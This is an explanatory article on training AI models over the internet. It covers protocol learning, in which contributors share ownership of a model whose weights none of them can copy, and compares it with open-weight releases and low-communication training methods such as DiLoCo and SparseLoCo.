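# Decentralised AI training networks and models whose weights no participant can copy

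## How a model is trained on many computers, and what "open" can mean

Decentralised training means training one AI model over the internet, on computers that no single party owns. AI companies usually train a large model inside data centres, on thousands of chips joined by very fast links. In a decentralised run, the chips belong to contributors, who are people or organisations that lend computers to the run. Each of these computers is called a node. Three companies, Pluralis Research, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models with billions of adjustable numbers this way, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI.

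Anyone who wants a strong model of their own currently has to wait for a company to give one away. The main appeal of decentralised training is that a network of contributors could make one instead. Chips and electricity cost money, though, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. Alexander Long proposes protocol learning, in which contributors own shares of a model that stays inside the network and that none of them can copy whole. This is conceivable because of what the nodes hold, and what they send one another, during training.

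### One training step

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in tables (matrices) across a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies it by its own matrices, does a little more arithmetic and passes a new list up. The program that runs these multiplications is fairly short, and most of the money is spent on producing the weights. Anyone who holds all the weights can run the model and alter it.

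Training repeats one step, often hundreds of thousands of times. The step begins with the forward pass, in which a node runs a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, through the model's layers in order. The lists of numbers computed along the way are called activations. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program reduces these probabilities to a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next in the text.

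The backward pass then runs from the loss down through the layers. For each weight it yields a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. To get the gradients for one layer, a node needs that layer's weights, the activations that went into it, and a correction signal from the layer above (the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output). It then works out the matching signal for the layer below. Last comes the update, which moves every weight a small distance against its gradient:

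new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A model with a single weight shows the whole cycle. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and the right answer for an input of 3 is 9. The forward pass gives 6. If the loss is the squared error, it is 9, and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight becomes 2.18, and the same input now gives 6.54, which is slightly closer to 9.

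The forward pass takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so a full training step takes about six FLOP per weight per token. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Epoch AI gives the same figure for a run of that size.

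### Copying the model, or cutting it up

No single chip can do that much arithmetic in a reasonable time, so the work has to be divided among many chips. There are two basic ways to divide it.

Under data parallelism, every node holds the whole model and runs the forward and backward pass on its own slice of the batch to compute gradients. The nodes then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the separate gradients, so eight nodes with equal slices get the same result as one machine that processed the entire batch. The drawback is network traffic, because there is one gradient per weight and every exchange is therefore as big as the model.

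Under pipeline parallelism, each node holds only some consecutive layers of the model. A 32-layer model split evenly across eight nodes, for example, has four layers on each. The node with the bottom four layers reads the text and sends its activations to the next node, which computes its own four layers and sends the result on. The top node computes the loss. Gradients, the signals used to correct the weights, then travel back down the chain, and each node uses them to update its own weights. The nodes exchange activations and gradients, so the weights can stay where they are.

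Epoch AI presents splitting a model across a pipeline mainly as a way to save memory, since it lets a consumer graphics card help train a model far too big for it. For protocol learning, the effect on copying matters more. In a data-parallel run, every contributor has the full set of weights on their own machine and can copy it by saving a file. Contracts might forbid that, but the training method doesn't prevent it. In a pipeline, a contributor with one node out of eight has only an eighth of the model, which is useless alone.

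A group that wants to train a model together without any member holding all of it has to split the weights. Pipelines are one way to do this, and some projects instead distribute the "experts", parallel sub-networks that certain models contain. Alternatively, every node can hold a full copy that its owner cannot read, but this takes sealed hardware or encryption on top of the training method. Even when the weights are split, a contributor who runs many nodes, or who keeps leaving and rejoining at a different place in the pipeline, can collect the pieces one by one.

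### Why the internet is the obstacle

Ten billion weights at 32 bits each come to 320 billion bits, or 40 GB. Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), and at that speed sending the 40 GB once takes 89 minutes. This is close to the median upload speed on fixed lines in the United States, which the speed-testing company Ookla put at 68.31 Mbps in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

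Inside a data centre, the same transfer finishes almost instantly. NVIDIA, which makes most of the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI, lists a speed of 3,600 gigabytes per second per GPU for its newest links within a rack. That figure counts both directions (Tom's Hardware, *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*), so each GPU can send data at half that rate. Between racks, each GPU has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabits per second.

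Ten billion weights is also small by current standards. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The times below come from simple division, assuming 32 bits per weight.

| Link | One-way speed | 10 billion weights (40 GB) | 2.8 trillion weights (11.2 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 Mbps | 89 minutes | 17 days |
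| US median upload, early 2026 | 68 Mbps | 78 minutes | 15 days |
| Between racks, per GPU | 1.6 terabits/s | 0.2 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Within a rack, per GPU | 1.8 terabytes/s | 0.02 seconds | 6 seconds |

The in-rack link is 240,000 times faster than the home line. Improvements in home internet won't help much, because in-rack links are getting faster too. US upload speeds tripled in the four years to early 2026, while the speed of NVIDIA's in-rack links quadrupled over two generations of chips.

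Plain data parallelism needs the exchange at every step. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights and about 235,000 updates. Counting both upload and download, each update would take around eight days, and the whole run 5,000 years. For nodes on home internet connections to finish each exchange within ten minutes, the model can have at most about 600 million weights.

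Networks that train over the internet exchange gradients less often than the naive method in that calculation, and they compress what they send. This is how they have been able to train models with billions of weights.

The traffic in a pipeline depends on how much text passes through it and how wide its layers are (how many numbers each layer outputs per token), but not directly on the total number of weights. If the width is 5,000 and each number takes 32 bits, each token's output is 20 kilobytes at each boundary between nodes. A batch of a million tokens therefore sends 20 GB forward across each boundary and another 20 GB back, which is about as serious a problem as before.

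Timing is a bigger problem for pipeline training. A data-parallel node can work alone for a while between exchanges, but a pipeline node has to wait for its neighbour's activations. If the neighbour's owner switches the machine off, the chain breaks unless another node holds the same layers. Protocol learning needs the pipeline arrangement to keep the weights secret, so it depends more on slow, unreliable connections than data-parallel training does.

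### Three kinds of access

People call quite different things "open". It helps to separate three kinds of access to a model.

The most limited form of access is a paid interface. The customer sends text, and the company's computers run the model and return its output. The weights never leave the company, which can raise the price, turn customers away or retire the model. The company can also run out of machines. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

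When a model has open weights, anyone can download them. Moonshot had promised K3's weights for later that month, and once they were out, other organisations could modify the model and host it on their own hardware. A company can't take back weights that people have downloaded, but it can attach conditions to their use. In its data on models, Epoch AI classifies some releases, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, as open weights with restricted use. Open weights also reveal little about how the developer made them, because users don't necessarily get the training text or the code that processed it.

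An open process goes further, making the code and data public and letting anyone take part in the training. Public release and open participation don't always go together. A Swiss public consortium released a national model with its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), but it trained the model on public supercomputers, so outsiders could not contribute their own GPUs. In protocol learning, outsiders can join the training, but nobody gets the weights. A single scale from closed to open therefore doesn't fit all these models.

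The nearest thing to an official standard comes from the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. It published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. An open-source AI system must give everyone the freedom to use, study, modify and share it, for any purpose and without asking permission. To make that practical, the developer has to release three things:

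- the weights and other settings, under terms the Initiative approves (the definition suggests, without insisting, that these might include checkpoints from partway through training);
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data themselves may stay private, as BigDATAwire (2024) pointed out when the definition appeared. The definition is stricter about weights than everyday usage is. A developer who publishes only a weight file has not released "Open Source weights" in the Initiative's sense, because these must come with the code and the information about the data used to produce them.

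Few developers meet this standard. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for. (The ten-point list printed beside that finding is a different standard, the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no data requirement.) The standard may change. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes a series of meetings on the definition's future, which the Initiative has begun two years after version 1.0.

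A model whose weights no participant can copy does not meet the definition as it stands, even if many people helped to train it and its code is public. Changing the licence would not fix this, because the model is designed to withhold its weights.

### How good the freely downloadable models are

The case for contributor networks is weaker if companies already give away models nearly as good as the ones they sell. At the end of 2026, open-weight models come fairly close, and the strongest of them are Chinese.

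The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, against 368 for the closed leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

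A lag measured like this grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Still, other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, using Epoch's index of general capability. The four-month lag equalled 8 points on that index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

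The gap is wider on some tests. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyberattack and defence skills that closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, and that the gap was narrowing from an earlier six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

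The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. This is probably because developers tune models, on purpose or by accident, to questions that are already online. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score privately before they released anything. Both points suggest that 93 days is a low estimate.

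Three months, or even eight, is a short wait for a free model, but the supply depends on companies choosing to publish their weights and governments allowing it. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and seven of the eight were Chinese-built. Companies can change their minds about publishing. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which trailed the closed frontier by 71 days on Raschka's measure, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an interface. In the summer of 2026, Washington debated a ban on open weights before deciding against one.

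## The protocol learning proposal: shared ownership of a model nobody can copy

Alexander Long proposed protocol learning because he expects companies to stop giving away their best weights as training gets more expensive, and he does not expect volunteers to fill the gap. He set out the idea in an essay in October 2024, a workshop paper that December and a second essay in March 2025.

Long founded a company, Pluralis Research, to carry out the proposal. In *A Third Path* (2025), he announced that the company had raised $7.6 million in a first funding round led by the investment firms USV and CoinFund. Some of the proposal's public advocates are investors in Pluralis, so their enthusiasm is not independent evidence that it will work. Long recalls that when he started in December 2023, all but one of the researchers he talked to disagreed with him.

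### The argument

Long's argument comes down to four premises:

1. Companies will not keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.
2. Volunteers cannot supply enough computing to train comparable models themselves.
3. A network therefore has to pay its contributors, and the money has to come from what the model earns.
4. The model will earn nothing if someone can copy the weights and serve it more cheaply elsewhere.

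If all four are true, a network that wants to train a large model has to keep the complete weights from its own members. Long sets a strict standard for this. No group of participants may be able to extract a usable model for less computing than it would take to train one. (Pluralis later published a method aimed at this, Unextractable Protocol Models.)

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, expects free releases to end for mostly commercial reasons. He agrees that publishing weights is a good way to win over developers early on, but the company eventually has to earn back what it spent. He also expects companies to train more on private data, which makes publishing the resulting weights a legal risk. Falling prices don't reassure him, because kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 while Standard Oil built its monopoly. He thinks large technology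 companies are in an even stronger position than Standard Oil was, because they already own the products through which most people would reach a model.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) compares the computing power of volunteers with that of a large company. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated computers, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOP per second in March 2020, when the pandemic brought in more than two million devices. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which the paper puts at about 350 exaFLOP per second. This overstates the gap, because Meta's figure is a theoretical peak in a faster, less precise number format, but correcting for that would not close it.

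Public money is another possibility. A coalition of about 1,000 researchers used a computing grant to train the language model BLOOM, and published everything. The training run took 117 days and cost around €3 million. But Long argues that whoever awards the grant decides what the researchers train, and that the next model needs another grant. He prefers a network that attracts computers by paying their owners, as Bitcoin does.

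Long accepts that a data centre can serve a finished model more cheaply than a scattered network can. The weights therefore have to stay secret, because anyone who got hold of them could undercut the people who paid to produce them, or use the model in-house without paying.

### Shares and credentials

Under Long's scheme, contributors earn shares of the model as they train it, in proportion to the computing that the network has verified. He would give early contributors more for the same work because they take more risk, since nobody knows yet whether the model will be any good. He suggests, as one simple rule, weighting each contribution by the model's loss at the time. The loss drops steeply near the start, so early contributors would get considerably more per FLOP.

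Only the model's designers can train it during the opening period. They have to use some of their own computing to earn a stake, which should discourage half-hearted projects. They don't have to raise the money for the whole run, because they only need to persuade other people that a share will be worth more than the computing needed to earn it.

A trainer holds a credential, a digital token that the network requires before it will run the model. The trainer can sell it to a user at the market price. When the user spends it, the network absorbs it and issues a new one to the trainers, who can sell that one too. The trainers therefore keep earning revenue for as long as people use the model.

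Long left the technical details to later work. Some matter a great deal to contributors, such as how much use one credential should allow and what happens to someone who helps train the model and then leaves other people's machines to run it. Long expects trainers to stay on as hosts because their income depends on it. But hosting costs money every day, and the network has to cover that cost before it has anything to share out.

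### Why not pay by the FLOP?

A simpler scheme would pay contributors a fixed rate, in ordinary money, for each FLOP they verifiably perform. Long rejects this for four reasons.

He first argues that somebody would have to raise the full cost before training began, which would put the choice of model back in the hands of rich backers. Sending many small payments across borders would also be difficult, and the fees would fall hardest on small contributors. Relying on bank payments would shut out people without access to banks. Finally, a contributor on a fixed rate would have no reason to care whether the model turned out well, and could collect the same money for useless gradients that happened to pass the checks.

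The trouble with payments looks like the weakest of these points, since a network that can track tradable credentials can presumably track a digital currency too. The point about capital is stronger, but ownership only moves the burden to the contributors, who pay for chips and electricity now and may wait years for an income. Long sees a benefit in this, because people will put their computing behind models they expect others to want, much as bettors do in a prediction market. Contributors can also spread their risk over several runs.

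### One contributor's costs and return

An invented example makes it easier to see who gains and loses. Suppose a training run takes 10 million GPU-hours, and each hour costs a contributor $2, so the whole run costs $20 million. The loss averages 4 during the first million hours and 2 during the other nine million. A contributor's share is then:

share = (own hours × loss at the time) ÷ (the same product, added up over everyone)

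The denominator is 1 million × 4 + 9 million × 2 = 22 million. Someone who contributes 10,000 hours spends $20,000. Their share is 40,000 ÷ 22 million, or 0.18%, if they contribute in the early period, and half that if they contribute later.

Once trained, the model serves 30 trillion tokens over its lifetime at $2 per million, which brings in $60 million. Half of this pays for the machines that run it, and the trainers divide the remaining $30 million.

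Now suppose one participant copies the weights and sets up a service in a data centre. Running the model there costs $0.60 per million tokens, and the participant, who has no training costs to recover, charges $0.80. The network's own running cost is $1, so it can't match this price even if its trainers give up their entire income, and it loses all its customers.

| | Early contributor | Late contributor |
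|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Income with no leak | $54,500 | $27,300 |
| Profit with no leak | $34,500 | $7,300 |
| Income if a copy leaks after a third of the sales | $18,200 | $9,100 |
| Loss in that case | $1,800 | $10,900 |
| Loss if a copy leaks before any sales | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The risk of a leak does damage even if no leak happens, because people will consider it before they join. If a leak would come before any sales, the late contributor breaks even at a 27% chance of one. Above that, they would do better to use their GPUs for something else. The early contributor can tolerate a 63% chance, but also faces the risk that the model fails for other reasons.

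The same numbers can be used to test Long's claim that owners will do honest work. Suppose the late contributor sends in fake gradients, which cost almost nothing to produce, and nobody notices. If the fakes make the model slightly worse and cut the trainers' total income by 1%, or $300,000, the cheat loses only $273 and saves nearly $20,000. Ownership gives the designers and the largest contributors a good reason to care about quality, but it gives small contributors very little. Long accepts that a network would have to check their work in any case.

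### Goods that are expensive to make and cheap to copy

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) connects the proposal to the economic problem of appropriability, a producer's ability to capture the value of what it makes. The paper traces the idea to Kenneth Arrow's work of 1962. Capturing that value is particularly difficult with information, which can be very expensive to produce and cost almost nothing to copy. In the example above, the weights cost $20 million to make, but a thief needs only enough disk space to store them. Producers who expect their work to be copied this way may not make it at all.

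A related idea is excludability, the degree to which a seller can refuse people who don't pay. A cinema can turn someone away at the door, but the organisers of a firework display can't stop the neighbours from watching. Access to a model on a company's server is excludable, but published weights are not unless a licence or a court makes them so.

An ordinary company can stop others from using its model by keeping the weights on its own machines, and it can sue an employee who steals them. A network of strangers in many countries has no safe place to keep the weights and would struggle to sue anyone. Long therefore wants ownership to depend on the technology rather than on contracts.

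Excludability can be partial. A thief might collect enough of the model to save some of the training cost, but still have to pay for the rest. Long and colleagues measure this with the excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = computing needed to obtain an equivalent model by attack ÷ computing needed to train the model from scratch

"Equivalent" means within a chosen tolerance on a measure of performance. The computing that the attacker does while taking part in the network counts as part of the attack. A ratio of 0 means that the attack takes no computing, and a ratio of 1 means that stealing the model saves none. Long demanded a ratio close to 1 in 2024. The later paper sets a looser standard and suggests that anything above 0.1 is very likely beyond the reach of individual attackers and their coalitions.

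This depends heavily on the size of the run. A tenth of $20 million is $2 million, which many start-ups could pay, and the model in the example has $30 million of income to capture. A thief will care whether the attack costs less than the copy would earn. A ratio of 0.1 could therefore be ample protection for a model that costs a billion dollars and earns little more than that, but quite inadequate for a cheap model that sells well.

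The economists' work also contains an argument against selling access. Long and colleagues cite Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper on public goods for the idea of excludability, but that paper is mainly about goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. Weights are such a good. Running the network's model costs $1 per million tokens, so anyone who would pay $1.50, but not $2, goes without it even though their payment would more than cover the running cost. Arrow saw the same waste in charging for inventions, and concluded that government, or another body that doesn't have to make a profit, should finance research. Long rejected that solution when he dismissed grants.

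### Have companies stopped giving models away?

More than two years after Long's first essay, companies are still publishing weights, and the models are getting bigger. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July 2026, along with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Alibaba announced that it would do the same with a model of 2.4 trillion parameters. By November Moonshot had published a successor to K3, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and present the releases as a national achievement, but anyone can download the files.

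This makes business sense. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, points out that American export controls have left Chinese laboratories short of chips. When Moonshot publishes its weights, other companies run the model on hardware that Moonshot could not have afforded, and Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and access.

Long's own account partly explains why companies still release open weights. He wrote that giving away weights makes sense for a company that is behind. Some AI company is always behind, and it often has a lot of money. Meta, for example, kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026 but published 816 billion weights in October, as its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced. Days earlier, it had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed, according to Lambert (2026)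 in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*.

NVIDIA is a harder case for Long's argument because it makes its money from chips, and a good free model gives people another reason to buy them. In June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights, under an open licence (NVIDIA, 2026). It has also organised other companies to help with the next generation. NVIDIA's launch statement for the Nemotron Coalition (2026) named eight founding members in March, including the French developer Mistral AI, the search company Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab. NVIDIA and Mistral would build the coalition's first model on NVIDIA's cloud, while the others contributed data, tests and expertise. NVIDIA would then publish the result as the basis of its Nemotron 4 family.

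Kari Briski, an NVIDIA vice president, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that most organisations can't afford to build frontier models alone. Long would agree, but the coalition's solution is to pool expertise and have one very rich company provide the computers.

Two of the companies best known for decentralised training have joined it. Prime Intellect (2026) announced its membership in June and listed Nous Research among the other members. Prime Intellect is contributing more than 2,500 environments, which are practice tasks for improving a model after its main training. The company says that the hard part of making a frontier open model is now turning it into an agent that gets work done, and no longer the initial training. Both companies can take part without giving up decentralised training, but they have less need to train a base model over the internet if NVIDIA keeps supplying a strong one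 for free.

The coalition hasn't yet shown what it can do. NVIDIA said on 1 December that the first Nemotron 4 model would arrive in early 2027. The largest is likely to have at least a trillion weights, according to employees cited in Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026).

Long did allow that companies might recover their costs by means other than charging for access. NVIDIA's chip sales would be an example. But if companies can do that, they can keep releasing free weights indefinitely, and the argument for a paying network loses its premise.

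### Charging for weights that anyone can download

Long was right that developers would look for ways to get paid. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, compared the licences of several open-weight models. Anyone may download and modify Kimi K3, but a company with total revenue above $20 million in any twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to it. Alibaba put restrictions of this kind on its flagship Qwen3.8-Max but left a smaller model unrestricted.

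DeepSeek, by contrast, kept a standard permissive licence for V4-Pro and raised its own peak-time prices by 350%. MiniMax loosened its terms. It had banned all commercial use of an earlier model, and now asks only companies above $20 million for an agreement.

These licences haven't produced much money yet, but they could weaken Long's claim that a copied model earns nothing for its maker. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) reports in *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* that Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing deals with some smaller cloud companies. It is also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of what they make from K3. At least ten outside providers already offer K3. Most of those the report compares charge about the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the price collapse in the invented example above has not happened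 here.

A contributor network could try this too by publishing its weights, letting individuals use them freely and collecting fees from large hosts. It would need a legal body to sign the agreements and sue anyone who ignored them, which Long hopes to avoid. Such licences are also largely untested. Lambert expects many companies to ignore the terms of Meta's licence, which also sets a revenue limit, and expects Meta to pursue only the worst offenders. Still, a company with billions in revenue and a reputation to protect is much easier to collect from than an anonymous thief, and it is the kind of competitor that could harm a network most.

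The remaining case for protocol learning is that a network could keep going if companies stopped publishing weights. While companies still publish them, the network has to find paying customers for a model that competes with free ones, which makes a very large training run hard to finance.

### Can a model be open if nobody can download it?

Long describes protocol learning as a route to true open-source AI. The obvious objection is that people can't have the model. Compared with someone who downloads open weights, a user of the network loses several things:

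- The user can't run the model at home or without a connection. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, and it will go on running there whatever Meta decides later. A network's model disappears if its contributors find better uses for their machines.
- Privacy suffers. Businesses with sensitive data can keep an open-weight model on their own servers. In a plain pipeline, the user's text goes to whichever stranger runs the bottom layers.
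- Nobody can alter the model privately. The Chinese screen manufacturer BOE built a model for its factories from domestic open-weight models and its own production data, as People's Daily reports. With a protocol model, it would have had to ask the network to make the changes.
- Outside researchers can't open up the complete model to study how it produces its answers, or keep a fixed copy to test again later.

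Long calls the loss of access to the weights the "single compromise" in his scheme, and thinks it is worth making. He points out that nobody outside Meta can see the data behind its Llama models, change the training code or help make the next one. In a protocol learning run, the code and data could be public and anyone could join in. He considers this more important than access to the weights, because it lets people check that nobody has poisoned the model by tampering with its training to plant hidden behaviour. He also argues that no large community model will exist if contributors can't make money.

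He has a fair point about Llama and most other open-weight releases. But what he offers mainly benefits people who want to help build models, and far more people just want to use one. It doesn't restore a hospital's privacy. Public training data is also only a partial substitute for inspecting a model, because it doesn't show what the model learned from it.

People who do want to build also have difficulty breaking away from the network. In open-source software, a group that dislikes a project's direction can copy the code and continue separately, which keeps the people in charge accountable. A group that leaves a protocol learning network can take the code and the data, but not the trained weights, which are the expensive part. In the invented example, it would have to find another $20 million to replace them. Long makes the same complaint about Llama, saying that outsiders would need millions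 of dollars to train a new version even if they had the code and the data. But Llama's weights are published, so outsiders can at least start from the finished model.

A delayed release might recover some of what users lose. Contributors could agree to publish their layers together once the model had earned back its cost, much as an invention becomes free to use when its patent runs out. They would give up any later income, but that might not be much, since open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones.

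## Networks that train together and publish the weights: INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and others

Most networks that have trained large models over the internet publish the weights, so they don't need to prevent copying. Their main problem is slow connections, since plain data parallelism requires an upload as big as the model at every training step.

### Training alone, then averaging

The usual remedy is to let each node train alone for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed at Google DeepMind that this works for language models. (The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication.) Every node holds the whole model, and one round goes like this:

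1. All nodes start from the same weights, and each saves a copy of them.
2. Each node trains on its own share of the text for a fixed number of ordinary steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node compares its new weights with the saved copy to find how far every weight has moved.
4. The nodes exchange these changes and average them.
5. Every node applies the average to its saved copy. This is the outer step, and it leaves all the nodes with identical weights for the next round.

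Suppose two nodes start a round with a weight of 2.00, and after 100 inner steps one has 2.30 and the other 2.50. The changes are 0.30 and 0.50, which average 0.40, so the simplest outer step would set the weight to 2.40 on both. DiLoCo's outer step also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction moves faster. Plain averaging performed poorly in the paper's tests.

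In ordinary data-parallel training, all nodes compute their gradients at the same weights, but in DiLoCo their weights diverge during a round, and nothing guarantees that the average will be good. Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million weights, using eight nodes and 500 inner steps per round. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Data-parallel training with the same amount of text and computing reached 15.30, and its nodes communicated 500 times as much.

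Prime Intellect repeated the DiLoCo experiment in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), with weaker results. Its run matched data-parallel training only at the end, after 88,000 steps, whereas the original had matched it at around 64,000.

### Sending less each time

Nodes can also send less data through quantisation, which means using fewer bits for each number. For INTELLECT-1, the first large model trained this way, Prime Intellect divided the range of the changes into 256 buckets and sent only the bucket number for each weight, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. The receiving node looks up the average value in that bucket and does the arithmetic at full precision.

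If each participant sends its weight changes in 8-bit form after every 100 inner steps, a model with 10 billion weights needs a 10 GB upload per round instead of 40 GB per step. At 60 Mbps, the 10 GB upload takes 22 minutes, or about 13 seconds per inner step.

Sparsification goes further by sending only the largest changes. On its own this can seriously harm training, because a weight that moves slowly but steadily may never change enough in one round to be sent. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with error feedback. In its method, SparseLoCo, each node records what it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes. Suppose a weight moves by 0.01 every round, only changes above 0.03 are sent, and the record shrinks by 5% a round. The unsent total grows from 0.010 to 0.020, then 0.029, then 0.037,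 so the node sends it in the fourth round.

The record also carries past movement forward, much as DiLoCo's momentum does, so SparseLoCo drops the momentum. On a model with 512 million weights and eight nodes, each node sent 17 MB per exchange, compared with 512 MB for DiLoCo. SparseLoCo's loss was 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary data-parallel training. Leaving out more to cut the message to 5 MB raised the loss to 2.79, which is worse than DiLoCo's.

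The table below shows the savings for a model with 10 billion weights. The times cover uploading only. The last row uses the settings of Covenant-72B, a much larger model that a network trained with SparseLoCo.

| What each node sends | Size | Steps between exchanges | Upload time per step at 60 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gradient, 32 bits | 40 GB | 1 | 89 minutes |
| Every change, 32 bits | 40 GB | 100 | 53 seconds |
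| Every change, 8 bits | 10 GB | 100 | 13 seconds |
| The largest 1 in 64 changes, 2 bits each plus 12 bits for its position | 0.27 GB | 30 | 1.2 seconds |

Nodes still sit idle during each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this waiting. The nodes exchange a few layers at a time, on a staggered schedule, and keep training while the data is in transit. When the averaged layers arrive, each node blends them with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. With the change to each weight sent as a 4-bit number, a model with a billion weights reached the same loss as data-parallel training while exchanging 400 times fewer bits. The experiment used only two groups of machines, both owned by Google.

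### The price of adding nodes

Splitting the same training run among more nodes makes the model somewhat worse. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues used DiLoCo to train models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, dividing the text among one, two, four or eight nodes. With eight nodes, the smallest model's loss was 3.9% higher than under data parallelism, but the largest model's was only 1.1% higher.

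A percentage of loss is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into computing. Epoch AI reads these results to mean that going from one node to eight costs about as much as having 1.5 times less computing. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data gives a similar answer:

loss ≈ 19.226 × (number of weights)^−0.0985 × (number of nodes)^0.0116

Training on eight nodes multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or about 1.024. To offset that increase, the model needs 28% more weights. These experiments used 20 tokens of text per weight, so the text also grows by 28%, and the computation grows by a factor of 1.28 × 1.28, or about 1.6. The same calculation for the 2.4-billion-weight model alone, using its measured losses, gives a factor of about 1.3.

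Those experiments stopped at eight nodes, but the original DiLoCo paper went up to 64. Each node did a fixed amount of training, so 64 nodes used eight times as much computing as eight, yet perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. A model that small may have had little left to learn, but the result suggests that new contributors to an open network may not improve its model as much as the organisers hope.

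### INTELLECT-1: thirty donors and a guest list

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens of text in October and November 2024. The company decided who could take part. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) thank 30 donors of computing power, including Hugging Face (which hosts open models), the research firm SemiAnalysis and individuals who gave only their online names.

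The run began with four nodes and grew to 14, spread over North America, Europe and Asia. Each node was a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, so 112 chips were working together at the peak. These were data-centre machines, with connections of 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps. The slowest connection was about eight times as fast as the home upload speed in the table above.

A node took about 38 minutes to complete its 100 inner steps. Synchronising then took under two minutes when all the nodes were in the United States and usually seven or eight when they spanned three continents. The nodes therefore spent between 83% and 96% of their time computing. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the network dropped any that went silent for six seconds. Nodes joined and left without much trouble, except once, when four of the twelve running nodes disappeared together. Training became unstable, and the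 team went back to an earlier saved copy.

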